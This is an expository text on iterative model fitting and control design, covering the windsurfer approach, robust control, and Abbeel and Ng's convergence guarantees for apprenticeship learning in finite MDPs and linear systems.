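The car from the earlier examples shows why fast control is risky with an imperfect model. The model is $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t$, but suppose the real steering acts one step late, so that $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_{t-1}$. With the cost $x^2 + 0.01u^2$, which penalizes steering only lightly, the best policy for the model is $u = -0.99x$. In simulation, this policy removes 99% of the distance in one step, but the real car swings from side to side, and its swings shrink by only 0.5% per step. The gentler policy $u = -0.25x$ is much slower in simulation, but the real car settles without swinging.

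The penalty worked for the funnels, but flips and rolls need some fast changes in the inputs. The group therefore split the design into two phases. In the first, DDP computed the best sequence of inputs for a flight without noise. In the second, it designed the feedback controller, with each input defined as the deviation from the planned sequence, so the penalty applied only to unplanned changes.

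To reduce steady errors from wind and the model, the group used a different remedy, a running sum of past orientation errors in which older errors fade by 1% per step. An error in orientation made the controller's linear approximation less accurate, which worsened control and increased the error further. The sum had helped with the funnels but mattered less for the flips and rolls. A similar sum for position brought no benefit, and giving it a larger weight often made the controllers unstable.

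The group also simulated sensor noise and the delay from its signal filters. These two affected the controllers most, while random disturbances to the helicopter's accelerations had little effect. Simulating delays and sensor noise is therefore an easy way to find a fragile controller before a flight.

### Raising the demands in small steps

In the car example, the real steering becomes unstable when the gain reaches 1, but the swings appear much earlier. An engineer who starts at 0.25 and raises the gain gradually will see the warning in time. Lee, Anderson and colleagues, in *A new approach to adaptive robust control* (1993), built a refitting scheme on this idea. They called it the windsurfer approach, after the way people learn to windsurf, with gentle control at first and tighter control as they gain experience. Lee (1994), in *Iterative Identification and Control Design for Robust Performance*,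 gives the procedure:

1. Start with a rough model and a controller slow enough to be safe.
2. Raise the designed bandwidth slightly, redesign with the same model, and test. The bandwidth is roughly the highest frequency at which the output still follows the reference.
3. Repeat step 2 while the real response to a sudden change in the reference stays close to the designed response.
4. When the real response oscillates or overshoots much more than it should, refit the model with data from that loop. Simplify the new model, redesign at the same bandwidth, and return to step 2.

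Lee's first simulated plant has a sharp resonance at 3 rad/s, which the initial model, $0.8/(s+1.2)$, leaves out. The loop behaved well at a bandwidth of 0.02 rad/s but oscillated at 0.04. The first refit allowed a bandwidth of 1 rad/s, where the response overshot by about 10%, and the second allowed 2 rad/s, a hundred times the initial 0.02. Lee fitted the models in this example to the exact plant, as if unlimited noise-free data were available, so it tests the design steps more than the fitting.

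The oscillation at 0.04 rad/s may seem surprising, since the resonance is at a frequency 75 times higher. A stability test in Zang, Bitmead and Gevers (1995), in *Iterative Weighted Least-squares Identification and Weighted LQG Control Design*, explains it, and engineers can apply the test before they run a new controller. Let $P$ be the plant, $\hat P$ the model, $C$ the controller now running, and $K$ the proposed one. If $K$ stabilizes a model with the same number of unstable poles as the plant, it also stabilizes the plant as long as

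$$\left|\frac{(P-\hat P)K}{1+\hat P K}\right| < 1 \quad \text{at every frequency.}$$

Nobody knows $P$, but data from the old loop can take its place. The engineer estimates how the reference affects the control input in the real loop, $M = C/(1+PC)$, and computes the same response for the simulated loop, $\hat M = C/(1+\hat PC)$. A little algebra then gives

$$\frac{(P-\hat P)K}{1+\hat P K} = \left(\frac{\hat M}{M}-1\right)\frac{K(1+\hat P C)}{C(1+\hat P K)},$$

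where every term on the right comes from measurement or calculation.

For Lee's plant and initial model, the tested quantity at the resonance is 0.43 when the designed bandwidth is 0.02 rad/s and 0.85 when it is 0.04 rad/s. It reaches 1 at a bandwidth of about 0.047 rad/s, where the real loop also becomes unstable. Designing for 1 rad/s with the first model would therefore have made the real loop unstable. The test is usually stricter than necessary, and Zang and colleagues found that small violations at a few frequencies usually did no harm.

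*The Windsurfer Approach to Iterative Control and Identification Using an H∞ Algorithm* (Dehghani, Lanzon and Anderson, 2004) replaces judgement by eye with fixed rules. The designer raises the bandwidth by 10% at a time, as long as the design meets its specifications and the real and simulated loops stay close. When either condition fails, the designer discards the last controller and refits the model. On a simulated robot arm, the bandwidth rose from 0.1 to 1.0 rad/s with the first model, to 8.2 after one refit, and to 11.2 after another. An older windsurfer design had reached 12 rad/s, but its real and simulated tracking responses differed by up to 0.57, compared with about 0.1 for the new one. The closer match seems worth the 7% lower bandwidth. However, going from 0.1 to 11.2 rad/s in steps of 10% takes about 50 redesigns, which is a lot if each needs a trial on a real plant.

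How large a step is safe also depends on the loop's stability margin. *Iterative modeling & control design* (2004) uses a margin $b$ and a distance $\delta$ between two controllers, both on a scale from 0 to 1. After a change from $C_1$ to $C_2$, the new margin satisfies

$$\arcsin b_2 \ge \arcsin b_1 - \arcsin \delta(C_1,C_2).$$

For instance, if the margin is 0.4 and the change is 0.2, a margin of at least 0.21 remains. *Closed-loop identification with an unstable or nonminimum phase controller* (Codrons, Anderson and Gevers, 2002) uses a similar distance between model and plant. A new controller is guaranteed to stabilize the plant if its margin with the model is larger than this distance. If the current controller does not stabilize the model, the distance is at least as large as the current controller's margin with the plant. Slow controllers typically have large margins, so such a model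 may be too far from the plant to guarantee stability with any new controller.

### Using the last trial to change the cost

Zang and colleagues also use the old loop to adjust the cost function. They compare how strongly the real and simulated signals vary at each frequency, and put more weight on frequencies where the real variation is larger. If the variance at some frequency is four times what the model predicts, that frequency counts four times as much in the next design. The weighting is meant to improve performance and can increase the gain where the model is poor, so they rely on the stability test for safety.

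In the paper's simulation, the first controller had a predicted cost of 1.21 and a real cost of 11.74. Over six rounds, the real cost fell to 9.54, 8.55, 7.77, 7.05, 6.94 and finally 6.86, compared with 6.38 for the best possible controller. But the disturbance has a variance of about 6.4, so switching the controller off would have given a cost of about 6.4. The six rounds therefore mostly removed cost that the first controller had added.

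*Iterative modeling & control design* describes how engineers at a sugar mill used the same approach. They fitted a model to data from the existing controller and used it to design a new one. The measured variation in torque was worse than the design had predicted, so they adjusted the objective function and redesigned the controller twice with the same model. They then refitted the model, redesigned the controller, and made one more adjustment before stopping. Fitting a model was fairly expensive, so it made sense to design several controllers from each one.

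### Designing for errors the data can't rule out

The aim of robust design is a single controller that works for every plausible model. Suppose the data show only that the car's steering is between one and four times as strong as in the model. With $u = -kx$, the distance is multiplied by $1 - kb$ at each step, where $b$ is the steering strength. The gain with the best worst case is 0.4, which removes at least 40% of the distance per step over the whole range. The certainty-equivalent gain of 0.618 removes more if $b=1$ but, as in the first steering example, fails if $b=4$. If a refit narrows the range to between 3.8 and 4.2, the best gain becomes 0.25, which removes at least 95% per step. Lee calls robust control conservative because it guards against model errors without trying to reduce them. A refitting loop can both guard against model errors and reduce them.

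Holmberg, Valentinotti and Bonvin (2000), in *An identification-for-control procedure with robust performance*, fit a model by least squares to one closed-loop recording. The fit also gives an ellipsoid of plausible parameters around the fitted values. They then look for a controller that is fast and well damped for every model in the ellipsoid. They tested this on an iron ball suspended by a magnet, which is an unstable and nonlinear system, and reported high performance over a large operating range without repeated refitting.

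If no controller meets the specification, Holmberg and colleagues either relax it or lower the confidence level to shrink the confidence ellipsoid for the parameters. Relaxing the specification is safer, since a smaller ellipsoid is more likely to exclude the true parameters. The stated confidence is only approximate because it assumes that the fitting errors are white noise, which they say is never exactly true.

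A simpler option is to add a penalty to the predicted cost where the model is uncertain. Later methods often estimate this uncertainty with ensembles of neural networks. In the route example, adding two standard deviations, or 4, to the predictions for unfamiliar routes reduces the chance of choosing one of the hundred from almost 100% to about 2%. The penalty discourages plans that enter unfamiliar regions, whereas lowering Atkeson's $\lambda$ in those regions lets a plan ignore the model there.

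### What caution costs

The penalty also makes the robot miss good routes. If a single unfamiliar route has a true cost of 6, the robot will still choose the familiar one about 70% of the time. The mistake can then persist, as in the left-right example.

Slow controllers have a related problem. If the real loop behaves almost exactly as designed, the recordings contain little information about the model's errors. Lee, Anderson and colleagues found in *On robust performance improvement through the windsurfer approach to adaptive robust control* that refitting can improve the loop if the loss of performance from raising the bandwidth stands out clearly enough from the noise. Kosut (2001) makes the same point about windsurfers, who may learn something new about how to go faster from the last moments before a fall.

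A tighter controller can greatly reduce the amount of data needed to measure the model error. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the model error shows up in the output as a known pattern of average size 0.02. Measuring that size to within 10% takes about 2,500 samples. If a tighter controller increases the average size to 0.1, 100 samples are enough.

The choice of data for the refit therefore matters. Lee refits with data from the loop that has begun to perform badly, while Dehghani and colleagues first return to the previous controller, which is safer but probably yields less informative data. Engineers can also keep the cautious controller and add a known signal to the reference. Zang and colleagues report that a signal that was too weak often led to stability problems, while one that was too strong and poorly matched to the noise worsened performance.

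### Recognizing an exploited model

Several signs suggest that the design has taken advantage of an error in the model:

| What the engineer sees | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The controls jump between low and high values | Noisy derivatives, or a delay missing from the model | Penalize unplanned input changes; simulate the delay |
| The real response oscillates more than the simulated one | A model error near the frequency of the oscillation | Return to the last good controller and refit |
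| A signal varies more than predicted in one frequency band | A model error or a stronger disturbance in that band | Change the weights in the cost, or refit |
| The plan relies on states with few data | Costs there that the model may underestimate | Penalize uncertainty, or collect data there |

A real cost far above the predicted one is the most obvious sign that the design has exploited a model error, but it can have other causes. In the simulation by Zang and colleagues, the real cost of the first controller was 9.7 times the prediction. But the model assumed a disturbance variance of 1 instead of 6.4, so the real cost would have been 6.4 times the prediction even with no controller. Simulating the old controller as well helps separate these causes. If the model underestimates its cost by the same factor, the fault is probably in the assumed disturbance or the cost calculation. If the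 gap is much larger for the new controller, the design has probably exploited a model error.

The engineer can also look for this before the trial by comparing models fitted to different data, as described earlier. In the route example, the first model predicts about 7 for the chosen route, but a second model with independent errors predicts about 12.

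## When to stop, and the guarantee for finite MDPs

Abbeel and Ng decide when to stop the refitting loop by comparing the new controller with the teacher, using only total rewards measured on the real machine. They prove that with this rule, the loop ends after a limited number of rounds in a finite MDP. Agreement between the model and the latest trial is not a good stopping rule. The car with a gain of 0.2 behaved exactly as its model predicted, yet its cost was 79% above the optimum.

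### The algorithm and its tolerances

The engineer chooses two numbers in advance. The tolerance $\alpha$ is the largest acceptable shortfall from the teacher's expected total reward, and $\delta$ is the acceptable probability that the guarantee fails. The loop then runs as follows:

1. The teacher performs $N_T$ trials. The engineer records them and averages their total rewards.
2. The engineer fits the transition probabilities by counting, using all trials so far.
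3. The engineer computes a policy whose value in the fitted model is within $\alpha/8$ of the best possible value there.
4. The engineer runs this policy for $k_1$ trials on the real machine and averages their total rewards.
5. If this average is at most $\alpha/2$ below the teacher's, the loop stops and returns the policy. Otherwise the new trials join the data, and the loop goes back to step 2.

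With $\alpha = 1$ and a teacher who averages 8, the loop stops when a policy averages at least 7.5. The $\alpha/8$ in step 3 partly addresses the concern about double approximation in *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control*. The planner doesn't have to be exact, because its error takes up a fixed share of the tolerance.

A bad policy can pass step 5 by luck. Suppose total rewards vary from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1, and a policy's true average is 7. The average of 16 trials has a standard error of 0.25, so it reaches 7.5 about 2% of the time. Over 20 rounds with policies of this quality, the chance that at least one passes is 37%. Retesting each passing policy with 16 fresh trials reduces this to about 1%, which seems well worth doing.

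### What the theorem promises

If $N_T$ and $k_1$ are large enough, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the loop returns a policy $\pi$ with

$$U_M(\pi) \ge U_M(\pi_T) - \alpha,$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher's policy and $M$ the real system. The number of rounds is at most polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, the horizon $H$, the largest reward $R_{\max}$, $1/\alpha$ and $1/\delta$. The same is true of the required $N_T$ and $k_1$.

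The algorithm compares its policy with the teacher's, not with the optimal one. If the teacher averages 3 on a task where 9 is possible, a policy that averages 2.6 ends the loop. The final policy may be much better than the teacher's, since step 3 searches for the best policy in the model, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

An engineer could raise the target in step 5 to 9, but the loop might then never end. The model could underestimate the performance of every policy that reaches 9 and, as in the left-right example, no trial would correct it. The proof works because the teacher's data rule out this error for one policy, the teacher's own.

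### The Simulation Lemma

The main tool is a bound on how far a model's prediction for a policy can be from the truth. Kearns and Singh used a lemma of this kind for E3. In their lemma, the error for one state and action is the variational distance between the true and estimated probabilities of the next state, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If a car moves left with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays put, and the model estimates these probabilities as 0.85 and 0.15, the distance is 0.05.

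Suppose there is a set of state-action pairs for which this distance is at most $\varepsilon$, and the policy $\pi$ stays within the set for a whole real trial with probability at least $1-\eta$. Then the value of $\pi$ in the model $\hat M$ satisfies

$$|U_M(\pi) - U_{\hat M}(\pi)| \le H^2\varepsilon R_{\max} + \eta H R_{\max}.$$

The bound comes from comparing a real trial with a simulated one, with their random outcomes matched as closely as the probabilities allow. While both are in the same well-modelled state, they separate with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step, or at most $H\varepsilon$ over the trial. After that, their total rewards differ by at most about $HR_{\max}$. The first term is the product of these two bounds. The second term covers trials that leave the set of well-modelled states, which happens with probability at most $\eta$ and again changes the total reward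 by at most $HR_{\max}$.

The lemma allows the model to be completely wrong about pairs that the policy hardly ever visits.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the usual bound is loose when errors are large, because it keeps adding probability errors after they exceed the whole probability. For rewards between 0 and 1 and errors only in the transitions, their finite-horizon bound is

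$$H - \frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^H}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $H = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, this bound is 5.5, whereas $H^2\varepsilon$ gives 20, twice the most any policy could earn. An example shows that no smaller bound is possible. A machine earns 1 at every step, but in the model it breaks down permanently with probability 0.2 per step. The real value is 10 and the predicted value is 4.5, a difference of 5.5.

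### Why the loop has to end

The proof has four steps. The numbers below are for a small case with 10 states, 2 actions, a horizon of 10, rewards between 0 and 1, $\alpha = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$.

**The model stays accurate for the teacher.** The proof ignores every pair that the teacher meets in fewer than one trial in 3,200. Since there are only 20 pairs, the teacher meets an ignored one in at most one trial in 160. The demonstrations visit all the others often enough to bring their estimated probabilities within 1/1600 of the truth. By the Simulation Lemma, the model's prediction for the teacher is then off by at most

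$$\frac{100}{1600} + \frac{10}{160} = \frac18.$$

Later trials don't undo this, because each pair has its own entry in the table. Abbeel and Ng choose $N_T$ large enough that, with high probability, the estimates stay within the tolerance from then on.

**A failed test means that the model overrated the new policy.** With enough trials, each measured average is within $\alpha/16$ of the true one. Suppose the teacher's measured average is 8 and the new policy fails the test:

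| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| New policy, measured | Below 7.5 |
| New policy, true value | Below 7.5625 |
| Teacher, true value | At least 7.9375 |
| Teacher, value in the model | At least 7.8125 |
| New policy, value in the model | At least 7.6875 |

The last line follows from step 3 of the algorithm. The planner could have chosen the teacher's policy, so the policy it chose is at most 1/8 worse than the teacher's in the model. The model therefore overestimates the new policy's value by more than 1/8.

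In at least one trial in 160, the overrated policy must meet a badly modelled pair, one with an error above 1/1600. Otherwise, the lemma would have limited the prediction error to 1/8.

**This can happen only a limited number of times.** After about 1.2 billion visits to a pair, its error is below 1/1600 and stays there. With 20 pairs, the policies can therefore make at most 24 billion visits to badly modelled pairs. Suppose such a visit comes at least once in 160 rounds on average. The proof doubles the number of rounds to allow for bad luck, so the loop must end within about $320 \times 2.4\times10^{10}$ rounds.

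These numbers are so large mainly because the outcomes are random. On a machine with no randomness, one visit to a pair would be enough to learn it, and every failed round would reveal at least one new pair. The same example could then have at most 20 failed rounds after a single demonstration.

### What the published bounds ask for

With natural logarithms, the formulas give these values for the small case:

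| | Growth, without constants and logarithms | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, $N_T$ | $\lvert S\rvert^3\lvert A\rvert H^5R_{\max}^3/\alpha^3$ | $1.6\times10^{13}$ |
| Test trials per round, $k_1$ | $H^2R_{\max}^2/\alpha^2$ | $4.4\times10^5$ |
| Rounds, at most | $\lvert S\rvert^3\lvert A\rvert H^5R_{\max}^3/\alpha^3$ | $7.6\times10^{12}$ |

At one demonstration per second, the teacher would need about 520,000 years. Engineers can't use these numbers to plan a project, and the helicopter group never needed more than three rounds.

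Some of the excess comes from simple choices in the proof. It counts only one trial per round when bounding visits to badly modelled state-action pairs, although each round has 435,000 trials. Counting them all would reduce the limit to roughly 18 million rounds. Lobel and Parr's tighter lemma roughly halves the $H^2\varepsilon$ term when errors are small. The model's error could then be about twice as large, which would reduce both the demonstrations and the rounds by a factor of about four.

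The bound is still informative because it doesn't grow exponentially. Doubling the number of states multiplies it by about 8, and doubling the horizon multiplies it by about 32. The benefit isn't visible in the small case, which has only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ policies that assign one fixed action to each state. Testing all of them would take far fewer rounds than the bound allows. With 100 states there are about $10^{30}$ such policies, but the bound rises only to about $10^{16}$.

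It also shows that greedy testing can't keep failing forever when the data include runs of one good policy and the model can represent the machine exactly. That was not obvious, since the loop never explores on purpose. But the bound doesn't cover how the failures are spread over the rounds, how much damage they do, or whether a different teacher would help. The true number of rounds could also grow much more slowly than the formula does.

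### What later work says about the number of trials

Later results are stronger than the 2005 bound. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learner without a teacher can find a policy within $\alpha$ of the optimum in about $|S||A|H^3/\alpha^2$ episodes, up to constants and logarithms, and no method can do better in the worst case. For the small case, that is 20,000 episodes. The 2005 bound, also without constants and logarithms, requires 200 million demonstrations in the same case and guarantees only that the learner matches the teacher.

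The exploring methods can also use a different stopping rule. Their guarantees often limit the regret, the total shortfall from the best policy over all episodes. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how to get a single policy from such a guarantee by running a fixed number of episodes, then choosing at random among the policies used. If the regret after $K$ episodes is about $\sqrt{|S||A|H^3K}$, the chosen policy's expected shortfall in the small case is about 1 after 20,000 episodes. This rule needs no test against a teacher, but the learner has to try unfamiliar actions.

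Copying the teacher takes even fewer trials. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) proves that a learner that repeats the teacher's recorded actions falls short of the teacher by at most about $|S|H^2/N$ after $N$ demonstrations. In the small case, a shortfall of 1 takes about 1,000 demonstrations and no test rounds. No learner that sees only the teacher's behavior can improve on this rate in the worst case, even if it can ask the teacher what to do in the states it reaches. Knowing the transition probabilities helps. If the teacher also always takes the same action in the same situation, the paper's bound is about $|S|H^{3/2}/N$, or some 320 demonstrations for the same shortfall.

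If the teacher's rule also doesn't change during a trial, the horizon may matter less. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) bounds a squared distance between the copy's trajectories and the teacher's. In the small case, the bound is proportional to $30/N$ for any horizon.

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, show that the learner can roughly match the teacher without any test rounds. They reuse lemmas from Abbeel and Ng's proof but fit the model only to state-action pairs that the teacher visited often. Every other pair leads to a "dead state". A policy can then earn nothing by leaving the often-visited pairs, so the model can't overestimate its value by much. The teacher's own policy keeps nearly its full value in the model. The best policy in this pessimistic model is therefore about as good as the teacher's on the real machine. The number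 of demonstrations this takes also grows like $|S|^3|A|$ divided by the cube of the tolerance.

So the demonstrations that the 2005 theorem requires would be enough if the engineer planned pessimistically. The loop needs rounds of failures because its model's predictions can be arbitrary for state-action pairs with no data. But those predictions sometimes lead to a better route than the teacher's, which the pessimistic model rules out in advance. The trials also test assumptions that no analysis of the demonstrations can check.

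*Policy Finetuning* (2021) considers a reference policy, such as a teacher's, that covers what a good policy does. In the worst case, the best method is then either to design from the reference policy's data alone or to explore without the reference policy. Under weaker conditions on the reference policy, combining the two can be better than either. For a small finite MDP, Abbeel and Ng's loop therefore doesn't save trials in the worst case, so the argument for it has to be that its trials are safer.

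The structure of their argument has remained more useful than its numbers. *Hybrid RL* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) applies it to a method that learns the value of each action without a model. After each refit, either the learned values are consistent on the states that the new policy visits, in which case the policy is about as good as any that the earlier data cover, or the policy is visiting states unlike those in the data, in which case its trials will improve the fit. This method also needs no deliberate exploration.

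This guarantee is broader because it holds relative to every policy that the data cover, not only the teacher's. It also applies when values are not stored in a table, provided the function class contains the true value functions and dynamic programming updates to functions in the class stay in the class.

Song and colleagues use a small example to show why data from the learner's own trials matter. From the start, going left leads to a state where both actions earn 1. Going right leads to a state that no demonstration has visited, where only one of the two actions earns 1. Both routes can earn 1, so the learner may go right and then pick the wrong action. A single trial there shows which action is correct.

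### What the proof assumes

The 2005 proof for finite MDPs depends on several conditions that real machines often violate:

- **The recorded state is complete.** Hidden airflow made this false for the helicopter.
- **The machine doesn't change.** If it drifts, more visits to a pair need not make the estimate better.
- **Starts are repeatable.** Every trial begins from the same distribution of starting states, so a crash costs at most the rest of one trial.
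- **The reward is known.** So are the horizon, the starting distribution and an upper limit on the reward.
- **The teacher is consistent.** All $N_T$ demonstrations come from one policy. A pilot who improves with practice supplies a mixture, and the measured average no longer describes any one policy.
- **A table is practical.** The proof doesn't use any similarity between states. Dividing each of a helicopter's twelve state dimensions into ten intervals would give $10^{12}$ states, which makes the bound meaningless. Abbeel and Ng give a separate proof for linear dynamics.

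Repeatable starts are probably the most important condition on this list for anyone with an expensive machine, because the theorem permits trillions of failures, and the number of rounds it gives does not depend on whether a failure means a slow lap or a wrecked aircraft.

### Demonstrations after a failure

Abbeel and Ng's method needs all the demonstrations before the first test. In *Generalizing Apprenticeship Learning across Hypothesis Classes* (Walsh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2010), a teacher who has a better policy than the learner can demonstrate it after each trial, from the same starting state. The learner adds both its own run and the teacher's to its data, and learns the reward as well as the dynamics.

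Demonstrations make it possible to learn machines that would take a learner too long to work out on its own. For example, suppose a lock has 20 on-off switches and opens for only one setting. A learner without help may have to try about a million settings, because each failed attempt rules out only one, but a single demonstration reveals the setting that works.

A learner can find out which switches on a lock don't matter by making cautious mistakes. Suppose the lock has five switches and opens whenever the first and third are up. All five are up in the first demonstration, so the learner's initial rule requires all five. Later the fifth switch jams in the down position, and the learner predicts that the lock will stay shut. The teacher opens it anyway, and the learner drops the fifth switch from its rule. Each such correction removes at least one of the three irrelevant switches, so there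 can be at most three corrections.

A learner of this kind always makes a prediction, and it is wrong only a limited number of times. Walsh and colleagues call it a mistake-bounded predictor, and prove that any machine whose dynamics and rewards suit such a predictor needs only a polynomial number of useful demonstrations. They count a demonstration as useful if the teacher's policy is better than the learner's by more than a tolerance $\epsilon$. The proof sorts every trial into three cases:

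| Case | What happens |
|---|---|
| Explore | The learner's policy earns more or less than its model predicts, so its trial probably meets something the model has wrong |
| Exploit | The learner does about as well as the teacher |
| Explain | The learner's own prediction is right, but the teacher does better, so the demonstration probably meets something the model has wrong |

The "explain" case addresses the pessimism that can trap the standard loop. If the learner correctly predicts a return of 5 for its own policy and the teacher earns 8, the model must have undervalued the teacher's policy, since otherwise the planner would have chosen a policy with a predicted return of at least 8. No trial of the learner's policy would have revealed this error. "Explore" and "explain" both use up some of the limited number of mistakes, so after enough trials only "exploit" is left.

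The experiments took far fewer demonstrations than the worst-case bounds. In a simulated taxi task on a 5-by-5 grid, the learner received four to seven demonstrations per run and reached optimal behavior sooner than a leading method that had no teacher. In a simulated task of stacking three blocks, one learner ended up acting optimally even though its teacher used unreliable actions half the time.

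A human teacher also drove a small Lego robot through a version of the taxi task. The robot needed 5 demonstrations and 159 steps of learning when it already had a description of how the walls affect its motion, and 10 demonstrations and 516 steps when it had to learn that too. The robot received in advance the list of conditions that could matter, which makes the problem much easier than learning a table from nothing.

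### When the teacher should stand back

The 2010 learner never explores on purpose, so it relies on the teacher even for things it could easily learn alone. With a tabular model, the number of demonstrations it needs can grow with the number of state-action pairs. Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison changed both the learner and the protocol to avoid this in *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning* (2011).

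Their learner can output "I don't know" for facts that a reasonable number of trials would settle, such as how often an action fails. The planner assumes these unknowns lead to the highest possible reward, so the learner tries them. When learning a fact without the teacher could take exponentially many trials, as with the lock, the learner makes a cautious guess and relies on the teacher to correct it.

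Before each trial, the learner also reports the total reward it expects. Suppose the teacher's policy earns 8, the tolerance is 1, and the learner estimates values to within half the tolerance. The teacher then demonstrates only if the learner reports less than 7.5. A learner that expects 9 and earns 5 gets no demonstration, because its own failure will correct the model. A learner that expects 6 gets one, because its model must undervalue the teacher's policy. The number of demonstrations therefore depends only on the number of pessimistic mistakes. If the learner can't report its expectations, the teacher can watch a longer series of trials before deciding whether to demonstrate.

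In a simulated block-stacking task, the new learner used one demonstration to learn when each action is possible and then found the success rates by itself. It received another demonstration in only two of 30 runs. The 2010 learner kept receiving demonstrations for several more trials and learned the success rates more slowly.

In another simulation, the teacher was expert at hunting a monster but ignored berries that also earned reward. The 2010 learner hunted well but rarely discovered the berries. A learner that only explored spent most of its time on unsuccessful attempts. The combined learner found the berries on its own, then reported a low expected reward because it couldn't hunt. After several demonstrations it did both, and so outperformed its teacher.

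Walsh and colleagues justify the design by assuming that a demonstration is a much greater burden than a trial. That is reasonable for stacking simulated blocks. For a helicopter, a trial can easily be the greater burden, and Abbeel and Ng's objection to E3 applies again when the learner treats unknowns optimistically. An engineer could let the learner explore only where a failure is harmless and ask for a demonstration everywhere else.

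*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption of repeatable starts. The learner never gets a reset, and some of its errors would be permanent, but it can ask a mentor for help and apply the answer to similar states. The paper proves that both the learner's regret and its number of questions grow more slowly than the running time, even with infinitely many states, so the regret per step and the share of steps with a question shrink towards zero. The mentor has to remain available, and the learner needs a sound measure of which states are similar. A table with a separate entry for each state doesn't provide that measure.

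## The guarantee for linear systems, and how close to the optimum the loop gets

For machines with too many states for a table, Abbeel and Ng prove their guarantee a second time, assuming dynamics that are linear in the unknown parameters:

$$x_{t+1} = A\varphi(x_t) + Bu_t + w_t.$$

Here $\varphi$ is a fixed list of possibly nonlinear features of the state, and $w_t$ is fresh Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each dimension. The engineer knows $\varphi$ and $\sigma^2$ and fits $A$ and $B$ by regularized least squares. An earlier Stanford helicopter model had this form.

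For linear systems, the loop and its stopping rule stay the same, and with high probability the loop still ends with a policy within $\alpha$ of the teacher's. The number of demonstrations and rounds is now polynomial in the dimensions of the state and action (12 and 4 for the helicopter) rather than in the number of states.

The equation looks like LQR, but Abbeel and Ng add limits that textbook LQR lacks. The feature vector and the action each have length at most 1, and the reward lies between 0 and $R_{\max}$. The state therefore can't grow without bound, and the worst controller loses at most about $HR_{\max}$ per trial. In LQR, the car with the misjudged steering gets 47% farther from its path at every step. After 50 steps it is about 200 million times as far away, and its cost has grown by the square of that. The theorem doesn't cover such a loop, although an engineer who ends every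 trial at a set limit gets a similar limit on the loss.

In the design step, a standard recursion solves LQR exactly, but nonlinear features can make it hard to find a nearly optimal policy for the fitted model. Abbeel and Ng assume that the engineer has a planner that can find one.

### Why later data don't undo the demonstrations

Here all the data are used to estimate the same $A$ and $B$, rather than separate table entries, so data from failed trials can change what the model learned from the demonstrations. The failed trials are also hard to describe statistically, because each controller depends on all the noise that came before it. Abbeel and Ng avoid having to describe them by letting an adversary choose every state and action after the demonstrations, knowing the whole past but not the future noise.

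The proof treats one row of the model at a time. Let $z$ contain the features and the action, let $\theta_*$ be the true parameters, and let $\theta$ be some wrong ones. If $d = (\theta_* - \theta)^\top z$ is the gap between their predictions, the squared loss of $\theta$ on one step exceeds that of $\theta_*$ by

$$(d+w)^2 - w^2 = d^2 + 2dw.$$

The first term is never negative and the second averages to zero. No choice of $z$ can favour the wrong parameters on average.

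The demonstrations give the true parameters a lead over a $\theta$ that predicts badly in the states the teacher visits. The $d^2$ terms add up, and with high probability the lead grows in proportion to the number of demonstrations.

**The adversary almost never erases the lead.** Let $Z$ be the total change in the lead after the demonstrations. The quantity

$$Y = \exp\!\left(-\frac{Z}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

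starts at 1 and is a *martingale*, meaning that its expected next value always equals its current value. With Gaussian noise, the average effect of the $2dw$ term exactly cancels that of the $d^2$ term, whatever $z$ the adversary picks. A positive quantity that starts at 1 and behaves like this reaches a level $c$ with probability at most $1/c$. To erase a lead of $a$, $Z$ must fall to $-a$, and $Y$ must then reach $\exp(a/2\sigma^2)$. The probability that this ever happens is therefore at most $\exp(-a/2\sigma^2)$. (Abbeel and Ng print the exponent without the 2, but their martingale gives the weaker bound. The theorem holds either way.)

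The argument so far covers a single inaccurate $\theta$. Abbeel and Ng extend it to all inaccurate parameters at once by applying it to a finite set of parameters, spaced closely enough that every inaccurate $\theta$ lies near one of them.

For example, suppose only the car's steering strength is in doubt. The true value is 1, the wrong one is 0.8, and the noise has variance 1. If the teacher steers fully left or right at every step, $d^2$ is 0.04, so 500 steps give an average lead of 20. Once the lead is 20, the chance that later data ever erase it is at most $e^{-10}$, or 1 in 22,000, however many trials follow and whatever the controllers do.

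All of this assumes that the model class contains the true $\theta_*$. No model in the class exactly matches the pendulum with dry friction, so data from a new motion can justify changing parameters that were fitted to an old one.

### Why the failures run out

As in the finite case, a failed test means that the model overrated the new policy, and by the Simulation Lemma the policy must then reach badly predicted states with at least some fixed probability. Regression gives errors in the predicted state, which must be converted into the errors in probabilities that the lemma uses. If the prediction is off by $e$, the variational distance is at most $e/(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma)$. With $\sigma = 1$, an error of 0.1 gives a distance of at most 0.04.

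The proof for finitely many states could count visits to each state-action pair, but that doesn't work here because there are infinitely many states. Abbeel and Ng instead use a bound for online regression, where the learner predicts each new point before seeing it. It implies that the number of large prediction errors over $N$ rounds grows no faster than about $\sqrt N$, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the loop kept failing, that number would grow in proportion to $N$ and eventually exceed the bound, so the loop must end. For instance, if the bound were $100\sqrt N$ and failures produced at least $N/160$ large errors, the loop would have to end within 256 million rounds.

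Newer tools would probably lower this number a great deal. Vignola and colleagues use a lemma showing that the total squared prediction error grows only like the square of a logarithm. This limits how often large errors can occur.

### Matching a poor teacher

Suppose the teacher steers the car with the weak policy $u = -0.2x$. If the fit lands on the false model whose best gain is also 0.2, the first test repeats the teacher's policy and the loop stops after one round, at a cost of 2.889 per step instead of the optimal 1.618. The theorem still holds, because it compares the result only with the teacher. (The example needs limits on distance, steering and cost to meet its conditions exactly, but generous limits hardly change the numbers.)

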